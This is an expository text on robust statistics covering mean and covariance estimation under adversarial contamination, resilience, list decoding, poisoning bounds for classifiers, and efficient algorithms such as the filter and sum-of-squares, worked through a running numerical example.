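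Some quantities are much more sensitive to corruption than others. Suppose the data have variance 1 in every direction except one, where it is $1+\lambda$, and the task is to find that direction. According to *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015), the modulus is of order $\eta/\lambda$. At $\eta = 1\%$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, $\eta/\lambda$ is 0.1, ten times the order of the floor for a mean.

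With finite data, the forced error is at least of the order of the modulus or the best possible error on clean data, whichever is larger. In the running example these are about 0.01 and 0.1, so sampling error dominates. Ignoring constants, the two are equal at $\eta = \sqrt{d/n} = 10\%$, so an adversary would have to corrupt about 1,000 of the 10,000 points to force the error in estimating $\mu$ to grow by more than a constant factor.

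The nearest-member learner needs an adjustment for finite data, because the empirical distribution of a sample is always at total variation distance 1 from a continuous distribution. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2019), in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, offer two remedies. The first is to compare only the probabilities of half-spaces, which one can estimate from a sample to within about $\sqrt{d/n}$. The second is to enlarge $\mathcal{G}$ until it contains the empirical distribution of the clean data.

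### When nobody knows the corrupted share

All these figures require knowing $\eta$, or at least an upper limit on it. A learner can estimate $\mu$ about equally well without knowing either, but it is then much harder to say how close the estimate is.

Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, study regions that must contain $\mu$ with, say, 95% probability for any bad share up to 5%, and that should be small when the true share $\eta$ is small. The smallest achievable diameter is of order

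$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\ln(n/d)}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\ln(1/\eta)}}.$$

Even if the data are entirely clean, halving the first term requires raising $n/d$ to its fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million. If one knew that the data were clean, four times as many points would be enough. This is again because clean data centred at 0 look almost exactly like data centred slightly elsewhere in which 5% of the points are bad. The two differ noticeably only in the far tails, where few points lie.

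For a dataset of ordinary size, assuming the upper limit is usually more practical. In the running example, an assumed share of 5% contributes an error of order 0.05, which is still below the sampling error.

### Resilience

If $\mathcal{G}$ contains every possible source, the modulus is infinite and no guarantee exists. Diakonikolas and Kane give an example in which estimating the mean is easy without an adversary. Each source in their family produces one particular value $x$ with probability $\eta$, never repeats any other value, and has mean $x$. On clean data, the learner waits until a value appears twice, and that value is exactly the mean. But an adversary who replaces every copy of $x$ leaves no information about it in the data.

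The trouble is that a small share of the points carries information that the others lack. Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017), in *Resilience*, turn the absence of this problem into a definition. A set $S$ of points is $(\rho,\varepsilon)$-resilient around a point $m$ if

$$\Big\|\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T} x_i - m\Big\| \le \rho \quad\text{for every } T\subseteq S \text{ with } |T|\ge(1-\varepsilon)|S|.$$

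This condition means that if we delete any fraction $\varepsilon$ of the points, the average of the rest is within $\rho$ of $m$. This condition alone makes it possible to estimate the mean robustly, and the proof is short.

Let $S$ be the 9,900 genuine points that survive the attack in the running example, and suppose that $S$ is $(\rho, 1/99)$-resilient around its own average. The learner searches the 10,000 points it received for a set $S'$ of 9,900 points that is also $(\rho, 1/99)$-resilient around its own average, and returns the average of $S'$. Such a set exists because $S$ is one. Each set leaves out 100 of the 10,000 points, so the two share at least 9,800 points, which is 98/99 of each. By resilience, the average of the shared points is within $\rho$ of both the average of $S$ and the average of $S'$, so those two averages are at most $2\rho$ apart.

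$S'$ may still contain bad points, but they can't do much harm. If they pulled its average far away, deleting them would move the average back, and $S'$ would not be resilient. For example, a set that includes all 100 copies of $(1,1,\ldots,1)$ fails the test, because deleting them moves the average by 0.1, whereas deleting any 100 genuine points moves it by at most about 0.04. (The search is hopeless in practice, since there are about $10^{242}$ sets to try.)

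Deleting the points farthest out in one direction does the most damage. For a Gaussian, the top 1% of points along any direction lie on average 2.67 standard deviations from the mean, and deleting them moves the mean by 0.027 standard deviations. With plentiful data, the learner's output is therefore within $2\rho \approx 0.054$ of the survivors' average in any number of dimensions.

The example's 10,000 points are somewhat less resilient, with $\rho \approx 0.04$, so the bound is 0.08. The survivors' average can be another 0.04 from the clean average, which brings the total to 0.12. This is only slightly better than the 0.13 that an attack could achieve against a length check. But in 10,000 dimensions the same attack would reach about 1, while the resilience bound would stay below 0.1, given enough data.

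### How much each assumption is worth

The proof doesn't depend on the distribution being Gaussian, so one can ask how small $\rho$ is under weaker assumptions. The figures in this table are for unlimited data with a standard deviation of at most 1 in every direction, and they leave out constant factors.

| Assumption about the clean source | Best possible error | At $\eta = 1\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly Gaussian with known covariance | $\eta$ | 0.01 |
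| Tails no heavier than a Gaussian's | $\eta\sqrt{\ln(1/\eta)}$ | 0.02 |
| Bounded fourth moment | $\eta^{3/4}$ | 0.03 |
| Bounded variance | $\eta^{1/2}$ | 0.1 |
| None | No limit | No limit |

The last two orders of magnitude above "no limit" both have the form $\eta^{1-1/k}$. Steinhardt and colleagues obtain an error of this order when the average $k$-th power of the distance from the mean is bounded in every direction, and Zhu and colleagues show that no learner can improve on this order.

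Two sources with bounded variance show why some error is unavoidable. One gives the value 10 with probability 1% and otherwise 0, and the other gives −10 with probability 1% and otherwise 0. Both have a variance just under 1, and their means are 0.1 and −0.1. If an adversary replaces every nonzero value with 0, the learner sees only zeros and can't tell which source produced the data, so its answer is wrong by at least 0.1 for one of them. The resilience argument limits the error to about 0.3, because the learner's output is within 0.2 of the survivors' average, which is within 0.1 of the true mean.

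The difference between the first two rows depends on what the learner knows about the clean source. A Gaussian source and a copy of it with the top 1% missing both have thin tails, and their means are 0.027 apart. The data look the same whether an adversary deletes the top 1% from the first source or leaves data from the second alone. A learner that knows the clean source is exactly Gaussian can notice the missing tail and correct for it, but one that knows only that the tails are thin cannot tell whether the adversary removed those points or they never existed.

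Stronger assumptions about the source therefore lower the bound by up to a factor of ten at $\eta = 1\%$. But a guarantee proved for Gaussian data does not apply if the data only have bounded variance, and the true error may then be ten times the stated $r$.

### Other tasks and other kinds of corruption

Averages have a convenient property that other outputs lack: the distance between two of them obeys the triangle inequality. Zhu and colleagues extend resilience to an arbitrary loss by splitting it into two conditions on the source:

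- the parameters that are best for the whole source also do well on any part of it that contains a share $1-\eta$ of the probability;
- any parameters that do well on some such part also do well on the whole source.

Suppose two sources are within total variation $2\eta$ of each other and both satisfy the two conditions with $2\eta$ in place of $\eta$. The sources then have a large part in common. The best parameters for one source do well on the common part by the first condition, so they also do well on the other source by the second. An adversary can therefore make the learner confuse two sources only if the same parameters do well on both.

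For linear regression, the conditions require more than thin tails. Suppose only 50 of 10,000 patients take a certain drug. The column that records this contains only zeros and ones, so its tails are as thin as possible. Yet an adversary allowed 100 changes can delete all 50 patients' records, leaving no information about the drug's effect. Zhu and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that, along every direction, the fourth moment of the inputs be at most a fixed multiple of the squared second moment. If the noise also has a bounded fourth moment, the unavoidable increase in squared prediction error is of order $\eta$.

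Corruption can also move every point a little, as a badly calibrated instrument does. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the average distance that points must travel to turn one dataset into another. If the adversary may move points by 0.01 on average, the mean shifts by at most 0.01, so robust estimation of the mean is trivial. The variance can change far more. With 10,000 points, the adversary may move points a total distance of 100, and using all of it to move one point from 0 to 100 adds 1 to the average square.

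Deletion no longer describes what the adversary can do here, so Zhu and colleagues redefine a source as resilient if moving its points towards the average, within the travel allowance, barely changes the quantity of interest. For any one function of the data, two sources within $W_1$ distance $\varepsilon$ of each other can always be turned into the same source by such moves, and this shared source serves the same purpose as the 9,800 common points above. For data with a fourth moment of at most 1, the resulting error in the second moments is of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, or about 0.05 when $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

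*Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance* (2023) uses resilience to bound the modulus when the adversary plants outliers and the Wasserstein distance measures the error of an estimated distribution.

### The floor for staying close to the clean average

With unlimited data, the clean average equals $\mu$, so the floors above also apply to it. With 10,000 points, there is another floor that does not depend on disguising one source as another.

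Suppose the adversary replaces 100 random points with fresh draws from the clean source. Even a learner that knows $\mu$ and which points are new cannot recover the lost ones. As in the earlier thought experiment, the clean average remains uncertain by their weight times the typical distance of their average from $\mu$:

$$\eta\sqrt{\frac{d}{\eta n}} = \sqrt{\frac{\eta d}{n}} = 0.01.$$

No learner can therefore guarantee an $r$ much below 0.01 in the running example, even against this mild attack.

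Iverson and colleagues prove that the same term limits the shift, which compares a learner's output on corrupted data with its own output on clean data. Their theorem covers every estimator whose mean squared error on clean Gaussian data is at most a constant times $d/n$, wherever $\mu$ lies. For large $n$, its empirical sensitivity (root mean square, at the worst $\mu$) is at least a constant times

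$$\eta + \sqrt{\frac{\eta d}{n}}.$$

In the running example this is $0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02$, up to that constant, or a fifth of the sampling error of 0.1.

**An accurate estimator's output must vary from sample to sample**, and the square-root term comes from this variation. If one coordinate of the data's mean $\mu$ is raised by $1/\sqrt n = 0.01$, the new samples are hard to tell apart from the old ones. Over many such steps, however, an accurate estimator's average output must rise along with $\mu$. It can follow such small steps only if its output varies between samples by an amount comparable to the step. Summing over the coordinates gives a total variance of at least order $d/n$ for some $\mu$.

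Now cut the dataset into $1/\eta = 100$ blocks of 100 points, and let $X^{(i)}$ be the dataset with block $i$ drawn afresh. The Efron–Stein inequality limits the variance of any function of independent blocks:

$$\mathrm{Var}\,f(X) \ \le\ \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{100}\mathbb{E}\,\|f(X)-f(X^{(i)})\|^2.$$

If the variance is $d/n = 0.01$, the average squared change from redrawing one block must be at least $2\times0.01/100 = 0.0002$, which corresponds to a shift of about 0.014. Redrawing a block changes only 100 points, so the adversary is allowed to do it.

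The term $\eta$ arises because shifting a few points can look like shifting the mean. When the adversary can change at most about $\sqrt n$ points, Iverson and colleagues compare two ways of altering one coordinate. Either the adversary shifts $\eta n$ random points by $\delta$, or the true mean moves by $\eta\delta$, which shifts every point slightly. An accurate estimator must follow a change in the true mean, so if it cannot distinguish the two alterations, it must also follow the adversary's.

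Clean and corrupted data are hard to distinguish by their variance. Shifting 1% of the points by $\delta = 1$ raises the variance of that coordinate by about 0.01, but the sample variance of 10,000 points already fluctuates by 0.014 from sampling alone. A smaller $\delta$ makes the attack harder to detect and still moves the output by a constant times $\eta$.

For larger numbers of changes, the argument uses pairs of samples from two sources whose means differ by $\eta = 0.01$ in one coordinate. The total variation distance between the sources is about 0.004, so the two samples can be drawn jointly so that only about 40 of the 10,000 points differ. An adversary who can change 100 points can therefore nearly always turn one sample into the other. As $\mu$ goes from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, an accurate estimator's output must rise by about 1 in total, or about 0.01 per step on average. The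 adversary can cause a shift of that size without any change in $\mu$.

The slow procedure that looks for the repair altering the fewest points has an empirical sensitivity that matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. It returns the plain average when the data are clean, so its output on corrupted data stays within this sensitivity of the clean average, with high probability and for all attacks at once. Because of the logarithmic factors, this does not guarantee a distance of exactly 0.02 for 10,000 points. But the effect of the attack need not grow like $\eta\sqrt d$, as it does after a length check, and for small $\eta$ and enough data it can be a small fraction of the sampling error.

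### Half the data or more

If the adversary controls half the points, no learner can guarantee a single good answer. Steinhardt and colleagues explain that the adversary can copy all the genuine points, shift the copy a million units away, and add it to the data. Either half could then be the genuine one, so the learner can only guess.

Even when most of the data are corrupted, a learner can narrow the answer down to a short list. In list-decodable learning, a share $\alpha$ of the points is genuine, which may be well below one half, and the learner must return a few candidates, at least one of which is close to the truth. The list needs at least about $1/\alpha$ entries. For example, an adversary who controls 80% of the data can plant four shifted copies of the genuine 20%, and the learner can't tell which of the five is genuine.

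Steinhardt and colleagues show that $2/\alpha$ candidates are enough. Their learner collects sets of points that don't overlap, each resilient and each containing at least a share $\alpha/2$ of the data, until it can find no more. At most $2/\alpha$ such sets fit into the data. The genuine points must overlap substantially with one of them, since otherwise the genuine points left over would form another resilient set, and the learner would have collected it. By the same reasoning as before, a substantial overlap between two resilient sets forces their averages to be close. The overlap is smaller than before, so the bound is weaker:

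$$\text{distance} \ \le\ \frac{16}{\alpha}\,\rho_{\alpha/4},$$

where $\rho_{\alpha/4}$ is the resilience of the genuine points to deleting a share $\alpha/4$ of them. With $\alpha = 20\%$ and standard deviation at most 1 in every direction, the list has at most ten entries, and the formula puts one of them within about 18 of the truth. The proof is generous with constants, but even so the method is informative mainly when the competing clusters lie far apart.

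Choosing from the list requires information from outside the data, such as a few hand-checked records. A choice may not be necessary if the data are a mixture of several populations. Any of them can count as the genuine one, so the list contains an estimate for every population that is large enough.

### Limits for classifiers

A similar disguise works on labels. Suppose a mail filter learns under malicious noise, where each training example is bad with probability $\eta$, and that one rare kind of message makes up a share $s$ of clean mail. Only training examples can reveal whether this kind is spam. Genuine examples of it arrive at rate $(1-\eta)s$. The adversary uses every bad example to show the same kind of message with the opposite label, at rate $\eta$. If the two rates are equal, both labels appear equally often, and the data would look the same if the true label were reversed. A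 filter that gives all these messages one label is therefore wrong about all of them in one of the two cases, and its error is at least

$$s = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved this limit in the 1980s. It applies to any set of classifiers containing two that agree on one input and disagree on another, which covers nearly every set used in practice. The forced error is 1.01% at $\eta = 1\%$ and rises to 50%, the same as guessing, when a third of the examples are bad.

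Under strong contamination, the adversary can relabel half of the genuine examples of the rare kind, which balances the labels for a group of size $s = 2\eta$. In either model, the filter can halve the damage by assigning each label to half of these messages, for example by coin toss, because it is then wrong about only half of the group whichever label is correct. With strong contamination at 1%, this lowers the forced error from 2% to 1%.

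### One known test input

These limits apply to the average over all inputs. An adversary who targets a single known input can do far more damage with the same number of changes, because of concentration of measure. When datasets contain many independent points, nearly every dataset is only a few changes away from any set of datasets that isn't extremely improbable.

Fix a learner that makes no random choices and an input that the adversary wants it to get wrong. Let $A$ be the set of clean training sets on which the learner gets this input wrong anyway, and let $p$ be the probability of $A$. Let $D(X)$ be the smallest number of points that one must change to turn $X$ into a member of $A$. Changing one point of $X$ alters $D$ by at most 1. McDiarmid's inequality says that such a function of $n$ independent points rarely strays far from its average:

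$$\Pr[D \ge \mathbb{E}D + t] \le e^{-2t^2/n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr[D \le \mathbb{E}D - t] \le e^{-2t^2/n}.$$

Since $D = 0$ with probability $p$, the second inequality, with $t = \mathbb{E}D$, gives $\mathbb{E}D \le \sqrt{n\ln(1/p)/2}$. Putting this into the first shows that, except with probability $q$,

$$D \ \le\ \sqrt{\frac n2}\,\Big(\sqrt{\ln(1/p)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/q)}\Big).$$

Suppose the learner gets the chosen input wrong on 1% of clean training sets of 10,000 examples. With $p = q = 0.01$, the formula gives 304 changes, so an adversary who sees the whole training set can raise the failure rate on that input from 1% to 99% by changing about 3% of the data. With a million examples and the same $p$ and $q$, changing 0.3% of them is enough. The members of $A$ are possible clean datasets, so if clean data are always correctly labelled, every example the adversary inserts is also correctly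 labelled.

The number of changes grows like $\sqrt n$ only if $p$ stays fixed as the training set grows. For an input that the learner handles very reliably, $p$ may shrink exponentially with $n$, and the number of changes in the formula is then a fixed share of the data. The formula therefore does not rule out guarantees such as the error of order $k\eta$ that Chornomaz and colleagues studied for classifiers of VC dimension $k$. But the learner has to be extremely reliable on such an input. With a million examples and $\eta = 1\%$, the adversary succeeds almost surely on any input for which $p$ is at least $2\times10^{-22}$, and no test on clean data could confirm a failure rate below that.

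## Building an efficient learner for the mean

The search for a resilient subset works against every attack, but in the running example it would have to check about $10^{242}$ subsets. According to *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, every method known before 2016 for this problem had either a running time that grew exponentially with the dimension or an error that grew as a power of the dimension. Peter Huber complained in 1997 that a practical method should handle a regression with about 2,000 rows and 50 columns, and that this requirement seemed to rule out all the recent proposals.

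### Medians in 100 dimensions

The median of each coordinate is fast to compute, but its error grows like $\sqrt d$, from about 0.125 in the running example to 1.25 in 10,000 dimensions.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Every data point pulls it with the same force at any distance, so a single distant outlier does little harm. But 100 bad points pulling the same way cause as much error as before. If the estimate moves by $s$, each clean point pulls it back with an average force of about $s/\sqrt d$, so the forces balance when $0.99\,s/10 = 0.01$, which gives $s \approx 0.1$. Diakonikolas and Kane give the general order of this error as $\eta\sqrt d$.

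Tukey's median avoids the factor $\sqrt d$ by accounting for every direction. A point's depth is the smallest share of the data that lies on one side of a flat boundary through it, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. Its error is of order $\sqrt{d/n}+\eta$, which no learner can improve on by more than a constant factor. However, the Tukey median is NP-hard to compute.

### Bad points that move the average also raise the variance

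In 2016, Diakonikolas, Kamath, Kane, Li, Moitra and Stewart gave a polynomial-time estimator whose error due to contamination is of order $\eta\sqrt{\ln(1/\eta)}$ in any dimension. The same year, Lai, Rao and Vempala gave one with error of order $\eta\sqrt{\ln d}$. Both expressions are about 0.02 in the running example, where $1/\eta$ and $d$ are equal. There is evidence that no efficient method can remove the factor $\sqrt{\ln(1/\eta)}$ under strong contamination.

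The idea is that bad points can't move the average far without leaving a trace. Suppose a share $\eta$ of bad points moves the average by $s$ in some direction. Then they lie on average $s/\eta$ from the centre along that direction, and so they add at least about

$$\eta\left(\frac{s}{\eta}\right)^2 = \frac{s^2}{\eta}$$

to the variance there. For $s = 0.1$ and $\eta = 1\%$ this is 1, which doubles the variance. A computer can find the direction of greatest variance quickly, because it is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, and the variance along it is the top eigenvalue. Bad points that don't raise the variance much may escape detection, but then they can't move the average much either.

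To turn this into a proof, one needs to know that the clean data have no odd directions of their own, even after the adversary has deleted some of them. The condition is called stability. (It is a property of a dataset, unrelated to the worst-case stability of a learner.) A dataset is stable around a centre $m$, with tolerances $\delta$ and $\kappa$, if every subset $T$ that contains at least a share $1-\eta$ of its points satisfies, for every unit vector $v$,

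$$\big|v\cdot(\mathrm{mean}(T)-m)\big| \le \delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \big|\mathrm{Var}_v(T)-1\big|\le\kappa,$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_v(T)$ is the variance of $T$ along $v$. The condition on the mean is resilience, and the condition on the variance is new. Diakonikolas and Kane take $\mu$ as the centre and tie the tolerances together by $\kappa = \delta^2/\eta$. With about $d/\eta^2$ Gaussian points, which is a million here, $\delta$ is of order $\eta\sqrt{\ln(1/\eta)}$.

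Now let $Y$ be the corrupted data. Call the surviving clean points $G$ and the bad points $B$, let $D$ be the distance between their averages, and let $v$ point from one average to the other. The variance of $Y$ along $v$ is the variance within the two groups plus the variance between them:

$$\mathrm{Var}_v(Y) = (1-\eta)\,\mathrm{Var}_v(G) + \eta\,\mathrm{Var}_v(B) + \eta(1-\eta)D^2.$$

Suppose that $Y$ has variance at most $1+\lambda$ in every direction. By stability $\mathrm{Var}_v(G)$ is at least $1-\kappa$, and $\mathrm{Var}_v(B)$ can't be negative, so

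$$1+\lambda \ \ge\ (1-\eta)(1-\kappa)+\eta(1-\eta)D^2, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad D^2 \le \frac{\lambda+\kappa+\eta}{\eta(1-\eta)}.$$

The average of $Y$ lies $\eta D$ from the average of $G$, which lies within $\delta$ of $m$. Therefore

$$\|\mathrm{mean}(Y)-m\| \ \le\ \delta + \sqrt{\frac{\eta(\lambda+\kappa+\eta)}{1-\eta}}.$$

The key lemma is that if no direction has excess variance, the plain average is good enough, even with bad points still in the data. This does not depend on where the bad points are or how many the learner has found.

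In the running example of 10,000 points, let the centre be the clean average. Deleting 100 points moves it by at most 0.04, so $\delta \approx 0.04$. Through sampling noise alone, the clean data's variance is about $(1-\sqrt{d/n})^2 = 0.81$ in the direction where it is smallest. Deleting the most extreme 1% of points lowers this by nearly another 0.1, so $\kappa$ is roughly 0.27. In the direction where it is largest, the variance is about $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2 = 1.21$, so a learner can't use a $\lambda$ below 0.21. The lemma then gives $0.04+0.07 = 0.11$.

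That is hardly better than the 0.13 that the adversary achieved against a length check. The lemma's advantage is clearer with more data. With a million points, the lemma gives about 0.065, while the length check still allows 0.13. With 10,000 dimensions and 100 million points, the lemma still gives about 0.065, while the length check allows about 1.

### The filter

If some direction does have excess variance, the learner can use it to find bad points. The resulting algorithm is called the filter:

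1. Compute the average and the covariance matrix of the current points.
2. Find the direction $v$ of greatest variance.
3. If the variance along $v$ is no more than clean data could plausibly show, return the average and stop.
4. Otherwise, project all points onto $v$ and look for a cut-off beyond which there are many more points than a Gaussian would put there.
5. Delete the points beyond the cut-off, and go back to the start.

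A suitable cut-off always exists, because the variance depends only on how many points lie beyond each distance. If these counts matched those of a Gaussian at every distance, the variance would be close to 1.

The filter may also delete some clean points, but it still works as long as each round removes more bad points than clean ones. There are at most $\eta n$ bad points, so the filter then loses fewer than $\eta n$ clean points in total, and it must eventually stop because it runs out of bad points to remove. The proof therefore assumes that the clean data remain stable when somewhat more than a share $\eta$ is missing (Diakonikolas and Kane use $3\eta$).

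In the running example, the 100 copies of $(1,1,\ldots,1)$ raise the variance along their common direction from 1 to about 2. The largest variance in clean data would be about 1.21, so the filter doesn't stop. Sampling noise tilts the direction it finds by about 8 degrees from the true one, but this hardly matters because the bad points still lie about 9.9 from the centre along it. A Gaussian sample of this size would have 0.006 points beyond a distance of 5, on average, and the filter finds 100. It deletes them, recomputes the covariance matrix, finds no variance above about 1.21, and returns the average of the remaining 9,900 points. This average is about 0.01 from the clean average if the adversary overwrote random clean points, and about 0.03 away if it overwrote the 100 furthest out in the opposite direction. With only the length check, the attack had moved the average by 0.13.

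The adversary can make the bad points somewhat harder to detect by spreading them out. With 50 of them at distance 10 along one axis and 50 along another, the average moves by only 0.07, and the variance rises to about 1.5 along each axis. The filter still finds them, though it may need two rounds.

All this relies on knowing that the clean variance is 1. If the covariance matrix is unknown, the learner has to estimate it first, by applying a similar procedure to fourth moments. The fitted Gaussian's error in total variation is then of order $\sqrt{d^2/n}+\eta\ln(1/\eta)$, up to logarithmic factors. In 100 dimensions, the first term is 1 with 10,000 points, which makes the bound trivial, and it is still 0.1 with a million points. If the clean data are not assumed to be Gaussian and merely have variance at most 1 in every direction, a version of the filter has an error of order $\sqrt\eta$,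 the best order any learner can achieve under that assumption.

### Running time and the corrupted share

Computing the covariance matrix takes about $nd^2$ multiplications per round, or 100 million in the example, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. According to Hopkins and colleagues, the basic version needs on the order of $1/\eta$ rounds. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) describes a filter whose number of rounds grows only as a power of $\ln(d/\eta)$. Its total running time is $nd$ times logarithmic factors, which is not much longer than the time needed to read the data.

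So far, removing even those logarithmic factors has meant accepting a bound that depends on $d$. In *Improved Concentration for Mean Estimators via Shrinkage*, Catão, Resende and Orenstein (2025) start from a rough estimate and shrink each point's influence according to its distance from that estimate, in time proportional to $nd$. Their bound holds for all corrupted datasets at once and assumes little more than a finite covariance matrix, but for data with variance 1 in every direction it is at least of order $\sqrt{\eta d}$, which is 1 in the running example.

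The filter needs to know $\eta$ to decide when to stop. The survey *The Broader Landscape* reports that this mostly doesn't matter, and there is a simple way around it. We can run the learner for assumed values of $\eta$ of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, and attach to each estimate the error bound $r$ that would hold if the assumed value were large enough. We then pick the smallest assumed value for which any two estimates, among its own and those for all larger values, are no further apart than the sum of their bounds.

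Let $r^*$ be the bound for the smallest assumed share that is large enough. The estimate for that share passes the test, since it and the estimates for all larger shares are close to the same target, so the procedure stops there or earlier. If it stops earlier, the chosen estimate is within $2r^*$ of the estimate for that share, and so within $3r^*$ of the target. The user gets a good estimate but doesn't learn $r^*$, which is consistent with the earlier result that confidence regions are much harder to shrink than errors. The procedure fails if both the share and the covariance matrix are unknown, because a wide clean source can then look the same as a narrow one with outliers.

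### Recovering the clean average by exhaustive search

For recovering the clean average instead of $\mu$, Chen and colleagues give a slow algorithm and a fast one.

The slow algorithm looks for a plausible repair of the data, that is, a list of $n$ points $z_1,\ldots,z_n$ with two properties:

- it differs from the corrupted data in at most $\eta n$ places;
- the average of any $2\eta n$ of its points is within some limit $R$ of its overall average $\bar z$.

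It returns $\bar z$. The clean data themselves are one such repair, provided that $R$ is large enough to let Gaussian samples through.

To see that any other repair is nearly as good, compare it with the clean data $x_1,\ldots,x_n$. Each of the two lists differs from the corrupted data in at most $\eta n$ places, so they differ from each other in at most $2\eta n$. Let $S$ be a set of exactly $2\eta n$ places that includes all of these. Then

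$$n(\bar z-\bar x) = \sum_{i\in S}(z_i-x_i) = \sum_{i\in S}(z_i-\bar z) - \sum_{i\in S}(x_i-\bar x) + 2\eta n(\bar z-\bar x).$$

Both sums on the right have length at most $2\eta nR$, so

$$\|\bar z-\bar x\| \le \frac{4\eta R}{1-2\eta}.$$

What remains is the size of $R$. A group of $\eta n$ Gaussian points chosen in advance has an average about $\sqrt{d/(\eta n)}$ from the centre, and picking the most extreme group adds something of order $\sqrt{\ln(1/\eta)}$. Multiplying by $\eta$ gives the error that Chen and colleagues prove, up to a constant:

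$$\eta\sqrt{\ln(1/\eta)} + \sqrt{\eta}\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\beta)}{n}}.$$

Without the logarithms, this bound is $\eta+\sqrt{\eta d/n}$, or 0.02 in the running example. It has the same form as the lower limit on the shift of any accurate estimator. At this sample size, however, the constants make the proven bound much larger. Groups of 200 points require $R$ to be about 3.5, which gives a bound of 0.14.

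### Sum-of-squares

The fast algorithm also looks for a repair, but with a condition that is easier to check. The unknowns are the repaired points $x'_i$ and a flag $w_i$ for each point, equal to 1 if the program trusts the received point $y_i$ and 0 if not. The conditions are

$$w_i^2 = w_i, \qquad w_i\,(y_i-x'_i)=0, \qquad \sum_i w_i \ge (1-\eta)n,$$

together with a limit of $1+\lambda$ on the variance of the repaired points in every direction. The equation $w_i^2=w_i$ forces each flag to be 0 or 1, and the next one says that a trusted point must stay as it is. In place of a limit on every group of points, the program only limits the variance. Chen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}+\eta\ln(1/\eta)$, so that clean data pass.

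Even this system of equations may be hard to solve exactly, so sum-of-squares solves an easier problem. A probability distribution over solutions would assign an average to every unknown and to every product of a few unknowns. These averages would obey the equations above, and the average of any square would be at least zero. Sum-of-squares looks for any table of numbers that meets these conditions, whether or not it comes from a real distribution. The search is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimization problem, and takes polynomial time when the products are limited to a fixed degree. The algorithm then returns the table's entry for the mean of the repaired points.

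One can still draw conclusions from such a table. Suppose that the entry for a flag $w$ is $p$. Since $w^2 = w$, the entry for $w^2$ is also $p$, and the condition that $(w-p)^2$ has a non-negative average becomes $p-2p^2+p^2 \ge 0$, or $p\ge p^2$. So $p$ lies between 0 and 1, as it would for a real distribution. Any argument that uses only squares of low degree carries over in this way. The reasoning of the key lemma can be put in that form, with some care, and it yields an error of order

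$$\eta\sqrt{\ln(1/\eta)} + \sqrt{\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\beta)}{n}}}.$$

The second term follows from the lemma, where $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ are now both of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ and appear with $\eta$ under a square root.

The table compares the methods without constants and logarithms, for $d = 100$ and $\eta = 1\%$.

| Learner | Distance to the clean average | 10,000 points | 1,000,000 points |
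|---|---|---|---|
| Average after a length check | $\eta\sqrt d$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sum-of-squares | $\eta+\sqrt{\eta\sqrt{d/n}}$ | 0.042 | 0.020 |
| Exhaustive search | $\eta+\sqrt{\eta d/n}$ | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| For comparison: sampling error | $\sqrt{d/n}$ | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Exhaustive search needs about $d/\eta$ points to reduce the error to order $\eta$, and sum-of-squares needs about $d/\eta^2$. In the example, these are 10,000 and 1,000,000 points respectively.

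The sum-of-squares program runs in polynomial time, but it is very large. It has about a million unknowns in the running example, so a table of all products of two unknowns would already have $5\times10^{11}$ entries. Because the key lemma holds with the clean average as the centre, the filter should reach the same order of error, and it needs only a tiny fraction of the computation. Chen and colleagues need sum-of-squares for a different purpose, which is to construct a private learner.

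### A cluster that does not show

The fast algorithm does worse because it can detect an attack only through excess variance, and in a finite sample the variance fluctuates by chance from one direction to another. In random data with $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, extra variance below about $\sqrt{d/n}$ along one direction doesn't raise the top eigenvalue, and the top eigenvector is nearly orthogonal to that direction.

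The adversary can use this. Place the bad points at a distance $t$ from the centre along some direction, and give them ordinary Gaussian noise otherwise. They add $\eta t^2$ to the variance and move the average by $\eta t$. The cluster stays hidden as long as $\eta t^2$ is below $\sqrt{d/n}$, so the largest hidden shift is

$$\eta t = \sqrt{\eta\sqrt{d/n}}.$$

In the running example, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 0.1, $t$ is about 3.2, and the hidden shift is about 0.032. Spreading the original bad points evenly over ten perpendicular axes, at distance 10, has the same effect, because it adds 0.1 to the variance along each axis and produces a total shift of $0.1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.032.

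An adversary who has seen the clean data can cause a larger shift by using the direction in which the data have the lowest variance. The variance in that direction is 0.81, so the adversary can add 0.4 before it reaches the 1.21 that a learner has to tolerate. This allows $t\approx 6.3$ and a shift of about 0.063. If the adversary also deletes well-chosen clean points, the total shift is roughly 0.09, not far below the key lemma's bound of 0.11.

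Even the cluster at distance 3.2 would be easy to see along the right direction. In clean data, about 13 of 10,000 points lie more than three standard deviations from the mean on a given side, and the cluster raises this to about 70. But the right direction is unknown, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with $d$. Exhaustive search avoids the need to know the direction by examining every group of points, which is why it takes so long.

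### Evidence that the gap is real

Perhaps a cleverer fast algorithm would find the cluster some other way. Chen and colleagues argue that none can, by linking the recovery of the clean average to a testing problem. The tester receives $n$ points and has to say which of two sources produced them:

- a standard Gaussian with mean zero;
- a mixture in which a share $\eta$ of the points comes from a cluster displaced by $t$ in an unknown random direction, and the rest are shifted slightly the other way, so that the overall mean is again zero.

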